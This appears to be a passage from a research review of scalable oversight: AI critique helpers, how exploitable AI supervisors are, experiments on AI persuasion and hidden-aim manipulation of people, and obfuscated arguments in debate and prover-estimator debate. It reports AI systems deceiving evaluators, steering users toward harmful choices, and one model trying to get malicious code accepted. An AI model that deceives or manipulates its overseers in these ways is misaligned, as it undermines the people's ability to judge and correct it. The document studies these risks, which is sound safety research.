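Training on approval also assumes that the ratings are the annotators' own. Some annotators probably hand the work to a chatbot, and the experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests how this could make ratings less accurate. Their AI rater was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a vote among people. An annotator who passes such cases to a similar chatbot removes human judgment where it is most useful. If several annotators use the same chatbot, its mistakes will also look like independent agreement.

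Deliberately false labels are hard to spot because honest crowd workers already make so many mistakes that the few flipped labels needed for the attacks described earlier would barely lower overall accuracy. Users can also corrupt training by rewarding harmful answers on purpose. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could train a model to misbehave only with people who share that user's profile.

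### Helpers that point out flaws

Recursive reward modelling is meant to help honest annotators by giving them an AI that points out what they would miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first step of this approach in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Annotators received a passage and a summary of some aspect of it, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight critiques written by a model. To test whether the critiques helped annotators catch deception, the researchers included summaries in which human writers had planted a hard-to-detect flaw.

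Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without AI help and 45% with it. They wrote more critiques with help, and these were about as sound. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of them valid, compared with 73% of those written without help. But even with help, annotators missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes people only about ten minutes.

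Without planted flaws, it is hard to tell whether a critique has helped an annotator find a real problem or led them to see one that isn't there. On ordinary summaries written by the model, annotators found something to criticise in 78% of cases with help and 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had help. The help may have improved their judgement or just made them more suspicious.

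This helper had learned by imitating human critiques, so its training did not reward it for persuading anyone. CriticGPT, a later helper based on GPT-4, was trained with RLHF, which rewards the helper for winning human approval, just as it does the model being criticised. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial safeguard. Annotators usually inserted a subtle bug into a program before ranking critiques of the program, so they knew at least one problem that a good critique had to mention. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. But knowing about one bug doesn't help an annotator check a critique's claims about others.

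CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, it also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques contributed mainly by removing bad criticism. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided.

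McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, annotators who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave a substantially lower rating in only 6% of cases. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Nobody had planted flaws in these answers either, so some annotators may have accepted false criticism. Still, the result suggests that first annotators miss a good deal of bad work.

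The study did not test whether better bug-finding leads to a better model after training. McAleese and colleagues warn that it might not, since critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that are consistent across the labels. If every annotator reads the same helper's critique, a mistake in it can mislead them all.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a pilot that hints at this. Four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to settle anything, and the critique may have helped them converge on a fair score. But if it anchored them, their agreement is much weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be.

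*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with an AI that is usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not straightforward. According to earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite, having people make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on it.

Help can also make judges too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 verdicts by AI judges on whether work complied with a set of rules. An elaborate account of how the work was done did not make the judges miss errors, but it made some of them confidently reject correct work. Adding one label removed part of the effect. People may not react the same way, but a study that counts only missed errors would not detect this failure in human or AI judges.

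### Can the helper be fooled too?

A model that can mislead a person may also be able to mislead the person's AI helper. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes this its central objection to using one AI to supervise another. It rates several such plans by how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how much it would gain from this, and acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

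| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and other learned rewards | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

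The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper's output feeds into the reward. Audit tools carry less risk because developers don't train the system against their results, although some pressure returns if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes.

FAR.AI's best evidence that capable systems remain exploitable comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Because Go is adversarial, one would expect a top Go program to be unusually hard to exploit. In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever solves it. However, Go may be a poor guide to how well a language model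 criticises code.

A helper can be exploitable and still be useful, as long as its mistakes differ from the judge's. If a person misses 30% of flaws and a helper independently misses 30%, only 9% get past both. But if the person stops looking and trusts the helper, the share of missed flaws goes back up to 30%. That share can rise further during training, because a model trained against the pair is rewarded for flaws that both miss.

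Errors can then pass from one helper to the next. Suppose that each new helper makes a share b of undetected errors on its own account, and that a fraction or multiple g of the previous helper's error rate carries over:

e(next) = b + g × e(previous)

If b is 2% and g is 0.5, the error rate settles at 4% however long the chain becomes. If g is 1.5, it reaches 26% by the fifth helper. The safety of recursive reward modelling depends heavily on which case is closer to the truth, and the experiments with critiques don't show which. McAleese and colleagues tested only the first step and leave open whether critiques would work further up the chain.

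Amplification faces a similar problem for a different reason. FAR.AI rates the incentive for copies of the model to exploit one another as low. But a model may be well placed to trigger its own weaknesses, and a single bad answer in the tree of questions could "infect" the rest.

The usual reply is that checking is easier than producing, so each helper has an easier job than the system it checks. Saunders and colleagues illustrate this with a logic puzzle whose solution must satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding a solution may be hard, but a critic can refute a wrong one by naming a single condition that it breaks. Anyone can confirm that in seconds, so a human judge doesn't have to trust the critic.

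There is some evidence that the advantage persists as models improve. In the summarisation experiments, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The trend was less clear on the artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was general. They also trained neither the writer nor the critic with reinforcement learning, which might change the balance.

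The reply is weakest where a question doesn't break down into easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of climate policy, where judging a proposal may require economic forecasts that may in turn depend on climate forecasts. The reply also covers only the flaws that a helper reports. Their models could sometimes tell that a summary was poor without producing a critique that explained why, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes such flaws as problems that the models "can't or don't articulate". A person can check a reported flaw quickly, but can check a report of no flaws only by redoing the whole evaluation.

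## How easily can an AI persuade, manipulate or deceive the people it talks to?

Current AI systems change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than skilled human persuaders do. This isn't bad in itself for an oversight scheme, since a judge who starts out wrong should change their mind when a debater gives them a good reason. It is dangerous when a system can move a judge towards a wrong answer about as easily as towards a right one.

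### Reasons, manipulation and deception

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process. Simon equates manipulation with deception, but the distinction is useful because flattery or false urgency can sway a judge without any false statement about the question. Deception means getting someone to believe something untrue. A debater can deceive a judge even with true statements, by leaving out the facts that point the other way.

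These differences matter because each kind of influence needs a different defence. A judge can check an invented quotation against the source, but checking doesn't help when an AI presents only the true facts that favour one side. Somebody then has to supply the missing facts.

Experiments rarely separate persuasion through reasoning from manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix the two. So when an AI moves opinions by ten points in an experiment, the result usually doesn't show how many of those points came from good arguments.

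An AI can also have an incentive to manipulate people without intending to, as the earlier RLHF examples suggest. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentive and intent as separate questions.

Most attempts to limit harm from AI persuasion focus on its outcomes, according to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024). Outcomes are hard to assess in oversight, because people need oversight schemes most when they don't know the right answer. They have to examine how the AI persuaded the judge instead.

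### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments (the plans were published before data collection) with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

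The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to do well. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
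|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved opinions by nearly 13 points on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments exceeded the AI average.

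Forty-three of the debaters then tried again. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, though the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

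The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This is a correlation, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. But it fits the result of the restriction, and no clear difference between AI and human persuaders remained after adjusting for the number of claims.

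An earlier set of experiments, in which AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants, points the same way. According to Simon's summary, models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. This weakens one of the protections mentioned earlier, that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, because the model may not need that knowledge to be persuasive.

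Simon also reports that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than single fixed messages, so a judge who only reads a transcript may be somewhat safer than one who questions a consultant. According to Simon, training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than making it bigger. Hackenburg and colleagues only instructed ordinary models to persuade, so a debater whose whole training rewards winning verdicts could well be more persuasive than anything they tested.

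There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on judges. The participants gave opinions on policy questions, which often have no correct answer, and they earned nothing for being right. A judge deciding whether a program works has something definite to look for. The AI's lead over human persuaders also seemed to shrink a little with knowledge of the issue, from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little to 5.4 among those who knew more.

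Much of the effect wears off, but this does little to protect oversight. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A voter has time to recover before an election, but a judge gives a verdict as soon as the argument ends, when its effect is greatest. The verdict then goes into the training data, so the model will have learned from it even if the judge later reconsiders.

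### False claims work nearly as well as true ones

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If people naturally resisted false arguments more than true ones, a judge would have some protection even when listening to a single AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of such resistance. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, just as they did with accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

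Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more effective. People who talked to the AI promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards said they trusted AI more.

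True arguments had some advantages over false ones. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false argument. Debunking also improved the social media posts participants drafted afterwards, while promoting the conspiracy had little effect on those posts. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. If so, judges might also be more careful when they have to defend their verdicts to others.

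Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Developers can use such measures against people who misuse a model. They are less useful for oversight, where the model itself may not follow its instructions, or may have learned in training to mislead in ways its developers haven't noticed.

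Participants in these experiments heard from only one AI, as judges do in consultancy. The finding that corrections work is mildly encouraging for debate, where the opponent is supposed to provide them. But Costello and colleagues knew which side was right when they wrote their corrections.

### Hidden aims

In the experiments so far, the AI argued openly for its position. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested assistants with hidden aims. In a randomised experiment, 233 people talked to an AI assistant about either a financial decision, such as what to buy, or an emotional one, such as how to handle a conflict. Some got a neutral assistant that tried to help, some got one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the rest got one with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

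| Assistant | Moved towards a harmful option, financial | Moved towards a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics had no measurable additional effect, so a model with an incentive to steer people apparently didn't require instructions on how to do it. The decisions were scenarios rather than real purchases, and people may be more careful with their own money. The neutral assistant's 35.8% also shows that people's preferences shifted considerably without any manipulation.

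Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, so they can be used to test how AI deception affects real behaviour. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received an email written entirely by AI, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts and well above the 12% for generic phishing emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the two higher rates could each be off by 20 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that AI performed in the same range as the experts, but not which was better. The recipients were also going through their inboxes, whereas a judge would be looking for deception.

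*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that AI systems beat humans at deception in AISI's research, and treats deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate abilities. Relationship-seeking could matter in recursive reward modelling if a judge works with the same helper for months. A debate judge who meets each debater once has less opportunity to become attached.

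AI systems have also tried to influence people without being told to. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, during a cybersecurity test, tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

### Experts who follow an AI's lead

Of these experiments, the one closest to a judge's work involved no deception about the facts. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin toss that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour, and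 the agent made the best honest case for it.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An agent with no influence would have matched their choices half the time, so the coin toss in effect settled about 72% of the decisions. The agent's leanings on method also predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this second analysis in advance.

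Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. An analyst with no strong view might reasonably take its suggestion to save effort for other work. A judge checking a fact would have more reason to resist. But some of the work in these schemes closely resembles what the analysts did. In amplification, people decide how to split up a question, which may have several sensible answers. An AI that suggests the split could influence the final answer without saying anything false.

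Perhaps more worryingly, when Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. So asking judges to explain their verdicts may not reveal an AI's influence.

Deference also makes judges' errors more alike. If two analysts each follow the same agent 86% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on about 76% of two-option choices, compared with 50% if eachchose at random.

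Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make them more careful. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

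A judge knows from the start that the debaters are AI systems, which could make judges more vulnerable than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, who weren't told. But judges have a duty to look for flaws, unlike people arguing about exercise. Warning a judge that one of the two debaters is lying is also much more specific than telling them that a debater is an AI.

### Do people have adversarial examples?

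In machine vision, an adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a program misidentifies it, even though people notice little or no difference. If people had similar weaknesses, an AI might sway a judge with input that contained no argument.

There is some evidence that alterations designed to fool machines also influence people, at least in vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered images to fool vision programs and then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example,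 which looked more like a cat, although neither looked like one. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

These effects are far weaker in people than in machines. A vision program may confidently call a vase a cat. People forced to choose between two pictures of vases lean only slightly toward one, and none of them would have said that the picture showed a cat.

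An AI has more room to influence people when they make a series of choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices, trained a second AI to exploit the imitation, and then tested the second AI on real people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two boxes to win rewards. The AI had to make the same number of rewards available on each box but could decide when to offer them, and it steered people to its preferred box about 70% of the time. In another, people had to press a button for some symbols and not for others, and the AI arranged the order so that they made almost 25% more mistakes. CSIRO, the Australian science agency where some of the work took place, describes the method in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour* as a systematic way to find and exploit weaknesses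 in how people choose.

An AI could use this on a judge only if it controlled a long series of things the judge sees, which most debaters don't. The games were also much more repetitive than weighing an argument. But the order of the steps does carry over. All three experiments first searched for weaknesses in a model, then found that people shared some of them. Debate and amplification both save human judges' time by using models that imitate them. A system that trains against such a model could come across real people's weaknesses in the same way, without experimenting on anyone.

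### Why is there so little sign of this outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI's persuasive influence in American politics and on social media and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign had AI chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand people texted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

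The election result is weak evidence, since many things affect how a party does, and advertisements aren't conversations. The reply rate is more informative because it shows that nearly all the voters ignored the chatbot before it had a chance to persuade them.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) similarly offers a best guess that AI persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping public opinion, is between the level of a typical person and that of a typical professional. Linch gives real-world evidence more weight than experiments, and points out that the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues involved very small sums. Participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser. These results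 may be weak evidence about larger donations.

Linch also suggests that experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be, because ethical experiments can't test lies about who the AI is or what it has experienced. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than 98% of real users, sometimes while posing as people with relevant experiences, such as a trauma counsellor. Oversight schemes can rule out many lies of this kind, because judges know that the debaters are AIs and have no personal experiences.

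The best measurement of the gap between covert and open AI persuasion comes from Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open one by 21.

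Kalla concludes that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a conversation about politics. An oversight scheme, by contrast, pays judges to read the arguments, keeps them on one topic and requires a verdict at the end. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention to long, dense messages, a description that also fits judging a debate. The 21-point figure is therefore probably a better guide for judges than the 1-point figure, although opinions on economic policy are very different from verdicts on whether a program works.

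Judges have advantages over voters because developers can pay them for correct answers, tell them to expect deception and give them questions with definite answers. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the model better at fooling evaluators even though the question had a definite answer and they earned more for getting it right. Of the remedies in these experiments, the specific correction that Costello and colleagues used worked best against a falsehood people had already accepted, but whoever wrote it had to know the truth.

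## How much can a judge read and check before accuracy falls?

A correction helps a judge only if the judge has time to read it and can check it. People read slowly, can keep only a little in mind at once, and tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Debate therefore tries to leave the judge a single small claim to check. But a debater first has to find the claim that contains the mistake, and some wrong arguments are so large that even an honest AI with a strong incentive to find the mistake can't.

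### Reading, remembering and trusting

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an idea of how fast people evaluate AI writing. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, or about 170 words a minute including the ratings. Individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes.

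The 5,000-token passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment would take roughly 22 minutes to read at 170 words a minute. Their evaluators had three minutes, so they must have skimmed or relied heavily on the model's own argument. More time would probably have helped, but 10,000 verdicts at 22 minutes each would take about 3,700 hours.

The story ratings provide little evidence about fatigue. One participant, a professional reader who worked much faster than several of the others, kept a steady pace through all 60 pairs. But people can keep up their pace while paying less attention, and story quality has no right answer to measure accuracy against.

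Memory limits judges too. Psychologists usually estimate that people can hold about four unrelated items in mind at once. A judge weighing ten subclaims against each other must keep rereading the text or rely on an overall impression.

People can prefer one answer overall even when they rate its sentences about as accurate as another's. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people rated a human's and an AI's comments on ableist language about equally for accuracy, sentence by sentence. Overall, however, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments and 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper attributes this to style and structure. Length could also sway overall preference in this way, but the study did not test it separately.

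*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's first suggestion when they had little time to decide. People also relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked ten AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures as well as flag them accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. This is a form of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, with sceptics catching more errors.

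An oversight scheme could easily create the same bias by letting judges approve an answer with one click but asking them to explain a rejection. Requiring an explanation either way would remove the difference in effort but slow verdicts down. Mistakes caused by this bias could also be hard to correct by majority vote, because many judges may make the same ones. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people who review a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors than people who start from scratch.

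### When nobody can find the faulty step

In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always point to the half that contained Alice's false count, because he could work out the right count himself. Debate can fail when Bob can't work out the right answer.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into 1,000 parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

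If Bob has to choose a claim to challenge, he can only guess. He picks a true one 999 times out of 1,000, the judge correctly confirms it, and Alice wins. Alice has made an obfuscated argument, a wrong argument so large that nobody, including an honest opponent, can find the faulty step.

Bob could instead say that one of the claims must be false but he doesn't know which. The judge then needs a rule for long arguments in which nobody has found a mistake. If the judge accepts them, Alice wins with a false claim. If the judge rejects them, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long, correct argument by saying the same thing about it. If the judge calls a draw, a dishonest debater gets the same result as an honest one with a long proof, so training doesn't favour the honest one.

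If one of 1,000 claims is false, a judge who checks them at random would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. At a minute each, that would take nearly 16 hours.

A judge might learn to distrust this argument, because a proof that Bob's test works is much shorter than a search for factors. Other cases may be harder to recognise. In formal logic, someone who wants to defend a false claim F can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. With a slightly more elaborate method, the defender can split each new claim in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

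Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges couldn't answer the questions alone. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or using ambiguous words. After the researchers changed the rules to stop this, dishonest debaters could still often build an argument whose mistake the honest debater couldn't find. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

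The honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps being correct, so the judges couldn't simply reject all such arguments. Part of the difficulty is that experts often know an answer from experience with similar problems. An argument that a layperson can follow may have to use completely different reasoning, and the expert may have no intuition about where it goes wrong.

These debates show that people can produce obfuscated arguments on real questions. They don't show how often trained AI systems would do so, and the researchers didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the mistakes. Amplification has the same weakness as debate. If somebody splits a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably, the person who combines the answers may not be able to tell that they're unreliable without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

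### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a claim is small enough for a human judge to decide.

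The scoring rewards the prover for spotting errors in the estimates. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 60% chance of being true, but the new estimates for its parts imply 80%. The prover gains 0.2 points if it had said 60% was too low and loses 0.2 if it had said 60% was too high. The estimator gets the opposite score. In the last round, the judge's verdict, counted as 1 or 0, replaces the implied probability. Later rounds carry larger rewards so that an honest prover who loses points early can win them back when the estimator or the judge contradicts a false estimate.

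Now suppose Alice is the prover and offers ten subclaims, one of them false, without knowing which. Bob doesn't know either, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If the judge decides that subclaim correctly, her average gain is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. Bob doesn't have to pretend that the main claim might be true, because he can assign probabilities to combinations of subclaims and say that exactly one of the ten is false. Confusion therefore no longer helps Alice, who can gain only by knowing more than Bob about where the mistake is.

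The guarantee therefore depends on Bob, the estimator, knowing roughly what Alice, the prover, knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that the two should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger prover could build arguments that it understands and the estimator doesn't.

Bob may also need much more computing power. The proof's upper limit on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that good estimates exist. It constructs them using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so Bob would have to learn to make good estimates through training.

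### Which arguments survive the estimator?

The protocol restricts honest provers to arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one subclaim. Formally, these arguments must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means the argument can tolerate mistakes.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers support it. The table compares two versions of this claim with a long proof.

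| Argument | Supporting subclaims that must be false to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 1,000 necessary steps | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 |

The proof does badly because a dishonest estimator can attack it while being almost right about every step. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct. Bob can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step contains a mistake, and that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.001 off on each step, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for the false argument about factors, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator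 can still defeat a dishonest prover on average, whether or not the argument is stable.

The first version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability differently. The definition above comes from the July 2026 revision, which corrects the error.

How much the protocol helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but this is hard to verify, for the reasons given in the discussion of shared mistakes. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think the result should change views much on obfuscated arguments, because the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. The protocol rules out any argument in which small errors add up, including proofs where every step has to be right. Irving agreed that the result wasn't a substantial update on the problem.

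Barnes also gave reasons why the problem might be rarer than it looked in 2020. Her general method for constructing obfuscated arguments may fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Mathematical proofs may not need debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This seems sensible for mathematics, but it would help less with a long real-world plan, where every step has to work and no computer can check whether it will.

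The first attempt to train models in this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator. The models debated questions about long passages, and stronger AI models replaced the human at the end. Instead of truthful reasoning, training produced strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

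Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without ordinary training ever finding the honest strategy. They argue that the models' small size wasn't the only problem. But the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so an experiment with more capable models could well turn out differently.

### How many human judgments does a debate need?

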